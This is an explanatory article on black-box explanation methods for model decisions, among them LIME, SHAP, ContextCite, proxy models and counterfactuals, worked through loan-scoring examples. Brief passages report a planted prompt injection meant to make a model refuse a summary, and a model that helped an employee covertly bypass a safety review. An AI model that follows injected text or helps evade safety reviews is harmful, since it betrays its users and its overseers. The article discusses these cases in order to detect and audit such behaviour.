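# Explaining a model's decision in a given context without access to its internals

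## What it means to explain one decision from the outside

Explaining a model's decision from the outside means working out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, using only further runs of the same model and without looking at the numbers inside it. The explainer, who may be an auditor, a researcher or a company's own engineer, changes the input, runs the model again and sees whether the output changes. This is part of explainable AI, the study of how people can make sense of what automated systems do. The same basic procedure applies to a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier and a chatbot.

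### The model, the input and the explainer

If f is the model and x is the single input whose decision needs explaining, the decision is f(x). For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, f(x) is usually a probability, such as the probability that a film review is favourable. For a language model, x is the context, meaning everything in the prompt and the conversation so far, and f(x) is a piece of text. The same context can produce different texts on different runs, so an explainer measures how often a given answer or behaviour appears. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) drew 30 responses to each version of a prompt for the comparisons in their evaluation data.

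With query access, the explainer can choose any input z and observe f(z), as often as time and money allow. The explainer can't see the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. The paper distinguishes it from white-box access to everything inside the model, from degrees of grey-box access in between, and from "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and documentation. The line between black-box and grey-box access is slightly blurred, because the paper counts the probabilities from which a language model samples its words as grey-box information, yet a classifier often reports a probability as its ordinary output.

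Methods that need only query access are usually called "model-agnostic" because they work on any model, whatever its architecture. Some researchers argue that the term should not be a synonym for "black-box", since a method that reads activations might also carry over to new architectures. Others reply that a method that looks inside a model must assume something about what is there, which makes it less agnostic. The objection is fair, but the term still usually refers only to query-access methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used it this way in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, and later work has generally followed them.

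Explaining f(x) is also a narrower task than explaining f. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls explanations of individual predictions, such as one patient's diagnosis, "local" and explanations of the model's behaviour across a whole dataset "global". Local explanation is often feasible where global explanation is not. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can easily explain why a model rates the sentence "This is not bad." as positive without being able to explain everything the model does with sentiment. But local approximations often mislead outside the small region of inputs they describe, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. For example, an applicant who learns that income decided her case may wrongly conclude that it decides every case.

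### Who wants such explanations, and why

In 2016, explanations usually came from building models that people could read directly, such as short decision trees, lists of rules or linear models with few terms. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model, first for the sake of accuracy, because developers could then use whatever model worked best. No short list of rules can predict the sentiment of arbitrary sentences, for example, because the vocabulary is too large and words such as "not" change the effect of their neighbours.

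Their second reason was that people need different things from an explanation. They cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. A separate explanation can be as long or as short as its reader wants. It can also use different terms from the model's own. For example, a model may compute with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while the explanation uses the words themselves. The last two reasons were practical. A team can keep the same kind of explanation when it replaces its model, and it can compare two candidate models even if one is a decision tree and the other a neural network.

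None of these five arguments shows that the resulting explanations are correct. Part of Ribeiro and colleagues' case depends on being able to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, and they concede several difficulties. Local explanations of one model may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on the other features. Where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well someone explains it from outside. Sometimes a simple, readable model is just as accurate, leaving little reason to prefer the opaque one.

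Many of the strongest models are closed, and this has since become a more important reason to explain decisions from the outside. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, give closed models and rapidly changing architectures as the main reasons for using the model-agnostic approach. An outsider can explain a closed model's answer only by querying the model. Developers and auditors also want to diagnose worrying behaviour by chat models and by AI agents, which are models that act through tools. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review.

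Some laws entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In the United States, lenders who turn down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

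The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, referred to as CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment had found her not creditworthy.

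In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to meet that demand. The Vienna court could, however, accept the company telling CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

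Queries can produce the kind of explanation the Court suggested, since anyone who can run the model can change an entry, run it again and report the new result. But the judgment does not let CK run the model. The company has the duty to explain, and it can see the internals too. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right. Whether a list of variations meets that requirement will depend on the national court and the case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part that certain high-risk systems play in a decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act's obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

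### Five steps that the methods share

This reasoning is old, and philosophers call it Mill's method of difference. If two cases are alike in every feature but one and their outcomes differ, we attribute the difference to that feature. Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that apply this reasoning by simulating the removal of parts of the input. Here is the full procedure, using "This is not bad." as the example.

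1. Choose the units, meaning the pieces of the input that the explanation will be able to name. Here they could be the four words. If the model responds to something that no unit captures, the later steps cannot find it.
2. Change some of the units. Deleting "not" leaves "This is bad." A careless change can alter several things at once, or produce an input so odd that the model reacts to the oddness.
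3. Query the model on the changed inputs. Four words that one can keep or delete give 16 versions, but twenty words give more than a million, so the explainer usually sees only a sample and may miss the versions that matter.
4. Summarise the results, for example as a number for each word, as a rule, or as the smallest change that flips the answer. A summary can hide how units work together: when Ribeiro and colleagues explained one neural network's verdict on this sentence, "not" and "bad" each received a positive weight, although only the combination made the sentence positive.
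5. Test the summary on new inputs, by using it to predict outputs that played no part in producing it. If the new inputs are too much like the old ones, a poor explanation will pass.

Liu and colleagues describe the first four steps more formally for a family of methods that includes LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of giving each unit a number. The explainer splits x into d units and writes each altered version as a string b of d ones and zeros, with 1 for an intact unit and 0 for an altered one. A perturbation procedure turns each b into an actual input z, and the model returns f(z). A learning algorithm then fits a simple explanation to the pairs of b and f(z).

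In this notation, the explanation can mention only what b records. Suppose a hiring model treats women's applications differently. The applicant's sex may show in her first name, in a pronoun in a reference and in the name of her school. An explainer who deletes one word at a time may see no change in the model's decision, because the other clues remain. The relevant unit here is a concept, a property that a person can name and that can appear in many different words or pixels. An example is "the applicant is a woman".

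Methods also differ in which output they explain. Some of those that Covert and colleagues compare explain the model's prediction, while others explain its loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. A word can raise a prediction a lot and still make it less accurate, so two otherwise identical methods can rank the same words differently without either being wrong.

The fifth step, testing the explanation, tends to get less attention. Neither framework treats it as part of producing an explanation, although both papers run tests to compare methods. The Austrian case gives a reason to include it. Anyone who had used the company's account to predict CK's result would have expected approval, so the refusal would have immediately shown that the account didn't match the decision.

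### Claims about behaviour and claims about computation

An explainer might report that the answer would differ if a certain sentence were removed from the prompt. This is a claim about behaviour, namely that f(x′) differs from f(x), where x′ is the context without that sentence. Anyone with query access can check it by running the model on x′. With a language model, they run both versions many times and compare how often the original answer appears.

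Suppose someone claims that a model internally represented a sentence in its prompt as a threat, and that this representation triggered a refusal. Queries alone cannot settle this claim because it is about the model's internal computation. For example, two programs might multiply whole numbers up to 100, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. No query can tell them apart, even though they use different methods, because their outputs agree on every input. Queries do still limit what the internal computation could be. If removing a sentence reliably changes the answer, something in the computation depends on that sentence.

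Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour that experiments can test. They exclude claims about the model's internal computation or the training data behind the behaviour. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly distinguish how a model functions from how it behaved in a given case.

Researchers disagree about how much queries alone can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, and that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues say that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable because many fail to identify which input features cause an output.

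Comparing two runs whose inputs differ in one sentence gives solid evidence about those two inputs, provided that the system tested is the one in actual use. A few such pairs do not establish what drives decisions of this kind in general. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

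Researchers judge explanations by several standards. The two that matter most for outside explanations are faithfulness and counterfactual simulatability. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's output, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's output on changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

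Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human must make the predictions. By their definition, a complete printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to a human reader. Simulatability also suits outside explainers because scoring a prediction takes only another query to the model. Some predictions would be right even without the explanation, since a reader can often guess the new answer from the original question and answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement.

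## Measuring how much each part of the input contributed

Most explanations built from queries alone take the form of an attribution, which gives each unit of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest method, called leave-one-out, removes one unit at a time and records how much the output changes. It takes one query per unit, plus one for the original input, but it tests each unit only while all the others are present. If two sentences in a prompt both contain the answer to a question, both score zero, even though the model needs one of them. More elaborate methods remove units in many combinations and differ mainly in how they turn the results into one number per unit.

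### Fitting a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Even a very complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to the one in question, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input, and the explainer reads the attribution off the surrogate. For a text classifier f and a text x, it works like this:

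1. Write each version of the text as a string b with one digit for each word, 1 if it stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Create a few thousand versions. For each one, pick at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the classifier on each version z and record f(z).
4. Give each version a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Versions that keep most of the words count for more.
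5. Fit a linear surrogate, g(b) = w₀ + w₁b₁ + … + w_d b_d, to the weighted results, with at most K words having a weight other than zero. These weights are the attribution.

In general form, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(b)]².

The loss L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier near x, and Ω penalises the surrogate's complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K words. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so they pick the words with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so pushes many to exactly zero. They then fit the weights of the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

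LIME's best-known example is a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that no one could have detected from its accuracy alone.

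Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. For images, the explainer greys out patches of similar pixels to measure their contribution. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, so no list of patches can explain the label. And if the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to x, no linear surrogate will be faithful, though the explainer can check for this by measuring how well the surrogate predicts the sampled outputs. Another weakness is that LIME depends on random samples and on settings such as σ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty.

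### Dividing the credit for a loan score

Suppose that a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explainer treats income and credit history as the two units, and removes a feature by putting a typical value in its place. The model then gives these scores:

- 0.2 with neither feature
- 0.5 with income only
- 0.3 with credit history only
- 0.9 with both

Income and credit history together raise the score by 0.7. Income alone raises it by 0.3, and credit history alone by 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, so an attribution with one number per feature has to assign it to one of them or split it between them.

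Leave-one-out gives income 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and credit history 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. These add up to 1.0, more than the total change of 0.7, because leave-one-out counts the shared 0.3 twice. Adding them to the starting score of 0.2 would give 1.2, which is outside the scale. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out credits each feature with the full 1, for a total of 2. Each number correctly measures how far the output would fall if that feature alone were missing, but the numbers don't divide the total change among the features.

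The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among cooperating players, can divide a change in a model's score among its features. Features are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. For example, if income is added first, it raises the score by 0.3 and credit history then raises it by 0.4. If credit history is added first, it raises the score by 0.1 and income then raises it by 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives income (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45 and credit history (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, which add up to the total change of 0.7.

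For M features, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features, each of the two possible sets gets a weight of one half.

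Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this formula together with LIME under the name SHAP. They define a class of "additive" attributions, in which the explanation is a starting value plus one number for each feature present. LIME belongs to it, as do five other methods they examine. They then list three properties that such an attribution should have:

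- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's actual output f(x). Game theorists call a similar property efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution does not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, once the explainer has chosen how to remove a feature. Two features that always add the same amount also get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP over LIME, whose usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The argument is strong if the aim is to divide a total fairly, but none of the three properties concerns what would happen if the applicant's income went up.

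### The same four scores, three straight-line fits

The formula needs the output for every set of features, which is rarely affordable. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids this by estimating all the Shapley values at once, with a weighted regression like LIME's. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a version that keeps k of the M features the weight

π(b) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

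where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, a version that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a version that keeps two has 1/8. When k is 0 or M the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, this means the surrogate must match the model exactly when all the features are present and when none are.

In the loan example, the surrogate must therefore give 0.2 with neither feature and 0.9 with both, so its two coefficients must add up to 0.7. The two versions with only one feature have equal weight, and the least-squares fit gives coefficients of 0.45 and 0.25, which are the Shapley values.

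An ordinary fit, in which all four versions count equally, gives the same two coefficients. The coefficient for income is the average score with income minus the average without it, which is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 − (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. The same calculation for credit history gives 0.25. But the starting value is now 0.125 instead of 0.2, so for the actual applicant, whose decision it should explain, the surrogate predicts 0.125 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.825 instead of the real score of 0.9.

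LIME gives nearby versions more weight. If each removed feature halves a version's weight, the coefficients become 0.50 and 0.30, and the prediction for the actual applicant improves to 0.867.

| | Model | Equal weights | Halved for each removal | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
| Credit history only | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.45 |
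| Both features | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.867 | 0.9 |
| Coefficient for income | | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Coefficient for credit history | | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

No straight-line surrogate can match all four scores, so the weights determine how the errors are distributed. Kernel SHAP is exact when both features or neither are present, and off by 0.15 when only one is. If the explainer gave almost no weight to the version with neither feature, the coefficients would approach the leave-one-out effects, 0.6 and 0.4. Kernel SHAP and the equal-weight fit agree here because there are only two features. If a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a coefficient of 1/4 in the equal-weight fit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide the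 credit for non-linear effects quite differently. If an explanation reports only the coefficients, the reader can't tell which weights were used.

Kernel SHAP also still requires many model calls. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked small language models for the probability of events such as bankruptcy and loan repayment, and computed SHAP values for the answers. With 21 features and five reference cases to supply replacement values, they estimated that Kernel SHAP would need about 2,205 model calls to explain each case. They instead used a method that averages over a few random orders of the features, which needed about 440 calls with four orders.

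### From features to sentences in a prompt

Language models add two difficulties, because the output is text instead of a number and the context may run to thousands of words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deals with the first by holding the model's response fixed and computing how probable it would be with some sentences removed from the context. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. The same method can explain a single statement within the response, using the probability of that statement given everything the model wrote before it.

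The rest of ContextCite resembles LIME, with sentences as the units. The explainer randomly keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability and records the probability p of the original response. A straight line fits poorly to numbers confined between 0 and 1, so the explainer converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. LASSO then fits a surrogate with few non-zero coefficients. All versions of the context are weighted equally, so the surrogate describes the model's behavior with about half the context missing as much as its behavior near the full context.

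In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to keep or remove 98 sentences, but 32 random versions were enough to fit a good surrogate. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear surrogate worked well here, unlike in the loan example. Few versions were needed because few sentences mattered, and the number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total.

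Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the sentences each method scored highest and measured how much the probability of the original statement fell. By this measure, ContextCite with 32 versions of the input matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on the models' attention weights or gradients. It also picked more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few queries. Its scores predicted the effects of removal less well when the units were single words. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

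ContextCite finds the sentences that led the model to make a statement, which may not be the sentences that support it. This is useful when a response misstates its source, because the sentence that led to the error gets a high score even though it doesn't support the response. A sentence that fully supports a statement can score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

ContextCite also helps to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document so that a model will follow them. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the injected text was the top-scoring sentence more than 95% of the time. In one exception, they had planted an attack in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make a small model refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who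 had set himself on fire. The researchers queried the model once more without the attack and it still refused, which confirmed that they had been wrong to attribute the refusal to the attack.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the method to fail in some cases. When many sentences carry the same information, the response changes only if all of them are removed, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent this. If a response gives a man's year of birth and then his age, the age follows from what the model has already written, so the explainer may find no source for it in the context. They suggest holding back a few of the random versions to test whether the surrogate predicts their results.

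ContextCite also needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which many closed models do not provide. Naudot and colleagues use only text, comparing each new response with the original and treating their similarity as the output. Because responses vary between runs, v(S) may have one value where the Shapley formula adds it and another where it subtracts it, in which case the attributions no longer add up to the total. Storing the first response for each set of units and reusing it restores the sum, but that first response is still partly random, so another run could give different attributions.

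### Getting by with fewer queries

Even with 32 versions, explaining a response takes 32 times as much computation as producing it, although the queries can run in parallel. Learning from past explanations can reduce the computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) trains a formula that uses the model's attention weights, which the model computes anyway, to predict the effects of removing text. It performs about as well as methods that query the model many times for every example, but it needs access to the model's internals. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) needs only a closed model's prompts and responses for training. The trained system can then score the sentences of a new prompt without further queries. The paper describes the result as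 observational, not causal, because it reflects which prompts and responses tend to go together. Finding out whether a sentence mattered in a particular case would still require removing it and running the model again. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still queries the model, but studies how few queries are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect at once. It gives a mathematical guarantee that holds if the model's behaviour is sufficiently stable.

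Another approach is to query a cheaper model instead. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 examples using LIME, with 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most expensive model in their study. They instead compute explanations on a small "proxy" model and apply them to the large one, since language models often behave alike. They first test the proxy by comparing the two models' explanations on up to 50 inputs from the task. The proxy passes if, with 99% confidence, its explanations are on average at least 90% as faithful as those computed on the large model. An explanation is more faithful the better its surrogate predicts the large model's outputs on altered inputs. Then, for each new input, they use the proxy only if both models give the same answer, and otherwise compute the explanation on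 the large model.

For GPT-4o, they report more than 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations at 11% of the cost. In the conference version, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put the cost at 9.5%. The saving depends heavily on the task. Averaged over the proxies that passed, LIME explanations of GPT-4o became 8.7 times cheaper for film-review sentiment but only 3.4 times cheaper for multiple-choice exam questions. Of the proxies that the first check approved, 98.9% were faithful enough. The researchers expect small and large models to agree less on tasks that need very strong reasoning, where their method would fall back on the large model more often.

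The proxy's explanations could also be used to improve a prompt. The team added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt for a sentiment task, then removed those that the proxy's explanation marked as harmful. Accuracy recovered to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% when they used GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

A model that does the same task as another is not necessarily a good proxy for it. AlMarri and colleagues compared the SHAP values of their language models with those of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, trained on the same financial data. On average, the SHAP values agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for only 55 to 60% of features, barely better than chance. The language models were not trained on the data, so a large gap is perhaps unsurprising, but it shows why Liu and colleagues check each proxy first.

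Plain LIME and a pure proxy both fail on long documents. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o yes-or-no questions about long legal contracts, including one of 6,000 words, and looked for the individual words behind each answer. They scored each explanation by deleting its top-ranked words and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. LIME with 1,000 queries and a proxy with 10,000 both scored 0. The contracts had too many words for the samples to separate the few that mattered from the rest.

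Focus-LIME uses the proxy only to narrow the search. It scores the paragraphs with the proxy and keeps the best, then does the same for the sentences inside them. It then queries the large model to score the words in the remaining sentences, leaving the rest of the document in place and unchanged. The method scored 0.481, about the same as a version without the proxy (0.489). If the proxy discards the decisive paragraph, the later queries cannot recover it, because they never alter that paragraph.

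The evidence is mixed on whether a proxy that behaves more like the model gives better attributions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested how well proxies could identify the parts of an AI agent's record that led to each action. Proxies that reproduced the agent's actions more often did not consistently give better attributions. Two small models that had low agreement with the agent's actions even ranked the right sources higher than the agent's own model did. However, outside annotators had marked which sources were right, so a proxy could do well by finding evidence that justified an action, whether or not the agent used it. The result therefore doesn't show that a dissimilar proxy can explain what the agent responded to.

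### What takes the place of a removed unit

The notation v(S) doesn't specify what the model receives when a unit is "removed", so every method so far has to. Most models cannot accept an input with a part missing. LIME deletes words and greys out patches of an image, ContextCite deletes sentences, and SHAP substitutes values from other data. Each choice defines a different v(S), and so a different attribution for the same decision.

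Deleting text can change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but deleting the sentence about Charlie makes it refer to John. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of removing a fact with the effect of introducing a false claim.

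For numerical features, the explainer compares the actual value with its replacement. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes Shapley values as explaining the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average value. An applicant with average income therefore gets an attribution of zero for income, even if the model depends on income more than on any other feature. If the explainer used an income of zero as the replacement instead, the same applicant could get a large attribution for income.

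Correlated features make the choice harder. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, giving 0.9 to high earners and 0.1 to low earners. Half the applicants are high earners, who all live in the north of the city. The low earners all live in the south. The task is to explain why a high earner from the north scored 0.9, using income and district as the features. If neither feature is known, the expected score is 0.5.

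One option is to fill in the missing feature from all applicants, ignoring the link between income and district. With only the district fixed, half of the filled-in incomes are high and half are low, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Income gets the whole 0.4 and district gets nothing. This matches how the model works, but it requires running the model on low earners in the north, who do not exist. The model's output for them may be arbitrary, since it was not trained on any such applicants.

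The other option is to fill in the missing feature only from applicants who share the known one. Everyone in the north is a high earner, so fixing the district alone gives an expected score of 0.9. The Shapley values are then 0.2 for income and 0.2 for district, although the model doesn't use the district. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this second way, but usually compute them by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the first option. The two options agree when features are independent.

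Both options are legitimate, but the first better shows what the model responds to, provided that the model behaves sensibly on unusual combinations of features. The second measures how informative each feature is about the score, which depends on the applicants as well as the model. A rejected applicant who learned from it that her district counted for as much as her income might move house without improving her score.

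### Why attributions can fail to predict changes

People often read attributions as forecasts. A positive number for income seems to say that more income would raise the score, and a zero seems to say that income makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, such readings are unsafe for any attribution with two properties:

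- It is complete if the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, meaning a chosen set of comparison inputs such as the training data.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that needs access to the model's gradients.

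A model with only one feature, income, shows the problem. By completeness, the attribution of income must equal f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. If two such models both give an applicant 0.6 and both average 0.4 over the baseline, income gets an attribution of 0.2 in each. Yet near this applicant's income, one model's score may rise with income while the other's falls. The averages can still match, because the models' scores for people who earn far more or far less can differ enough to compensate. The applicant would then need opposite advice in the two cases, even though the attribution is the same. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when a model's output depends on only one of them, that feature must get the same attribution as it would in a one-feature model.

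The theorem concerns a statistical test in which a user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours of the model near x, for instance that the score rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user recognises the first behaviour when it holds, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second, each taken for the model for which it is lowest. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and any other way of guessing also gives a sum of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a complete and linear attribution, the sum is never more than 1, whatever rule the user follows.

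The proof requires a feature that can vary continuously around x, a baseline that includes values further away, and a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near x and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. If the model is known to be linear, the problem does not arise. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete in this sense. It also does not directly cover sentences that are either present or absent, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. Credit can still differ from effect for such features. In the loan example, income has a Shapley value of 0.45, but removing it lowers the score by 0.6.

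The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on five standard datasets of tables and three of images. They checked whether one could use attributions to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near x, sometimes did much better on tables, but they were also near chance on images. The image tests were harsh because they treated single pixels as features, and few people would ask how one pixel affects a label. The results for tables are more worrying, since lenders and doctors use SHAP on this kind of data.

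The mathematics behind Shapley values is still sound, and people can rely on them to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the parts of the input. The mistake is using that division to predict how changing the input would change the prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that explainers state exactly what they want to know and then query the model about it directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can try random values of that feature near x and see whether the output ever moves by more than a set amount. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and it misses real effects less often as the number of queries grows, provided that the model's output cannot jump too abruptly. If the output changes no faster than the input and the feature can vary by 5%, then by their formula five random queries have a 92% chance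 of detecting an effect of at least 1% on the output. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features must vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a similar level of reliability.

Many practical questions take far fewer queries than that. If the loan applicant asks whether she would have been approved without her credit history, the lender needs only one query, which returns 0.5, and can compare that score with the cut-off for approval. She could not have learned the answer from either 0.25 or 0.45.

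## Finding what would keep or change the decision

A loan applicant usually cares more about whether she gets the loan than about her exact score. Two kinds of explanation describe what would keep or change a decision. A sufficient condition is a set of units that, if kept, preserves the decision whatever happens to the rest. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input, usually a small one, that would have changed the decision. Liu and colleagues describe these explanations as differing from attributions only in how the results are summarised. The explainer searches the model's outputs for a rule or a change instead of fitting weights to them.

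### One loan, three thresholds

Suppose the lender approves every score of 0.6 or more, so the applicant with 0.9 gets her loan. With a typical credit history she would have scored 0.5, and with a typical income 0.3. Either change would have led to a refusal, which gives two counterfactual explanations. The only sufficient condition for approval is her income and credit history together. Income and credit history therefore matter equally to this decision, although their Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.25.

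Shapley values divide up the score, so they stay the same wherever the lender sets the threshold. The conditions change with it:

| Threshold for approval | Smallest sufficient conditions | Smallest changes that lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Income and credit history together | Removing income, or removing credit history |
| 0.4 | Income | Removing income |
| 0.25 | Income, or credit history | Removing both |

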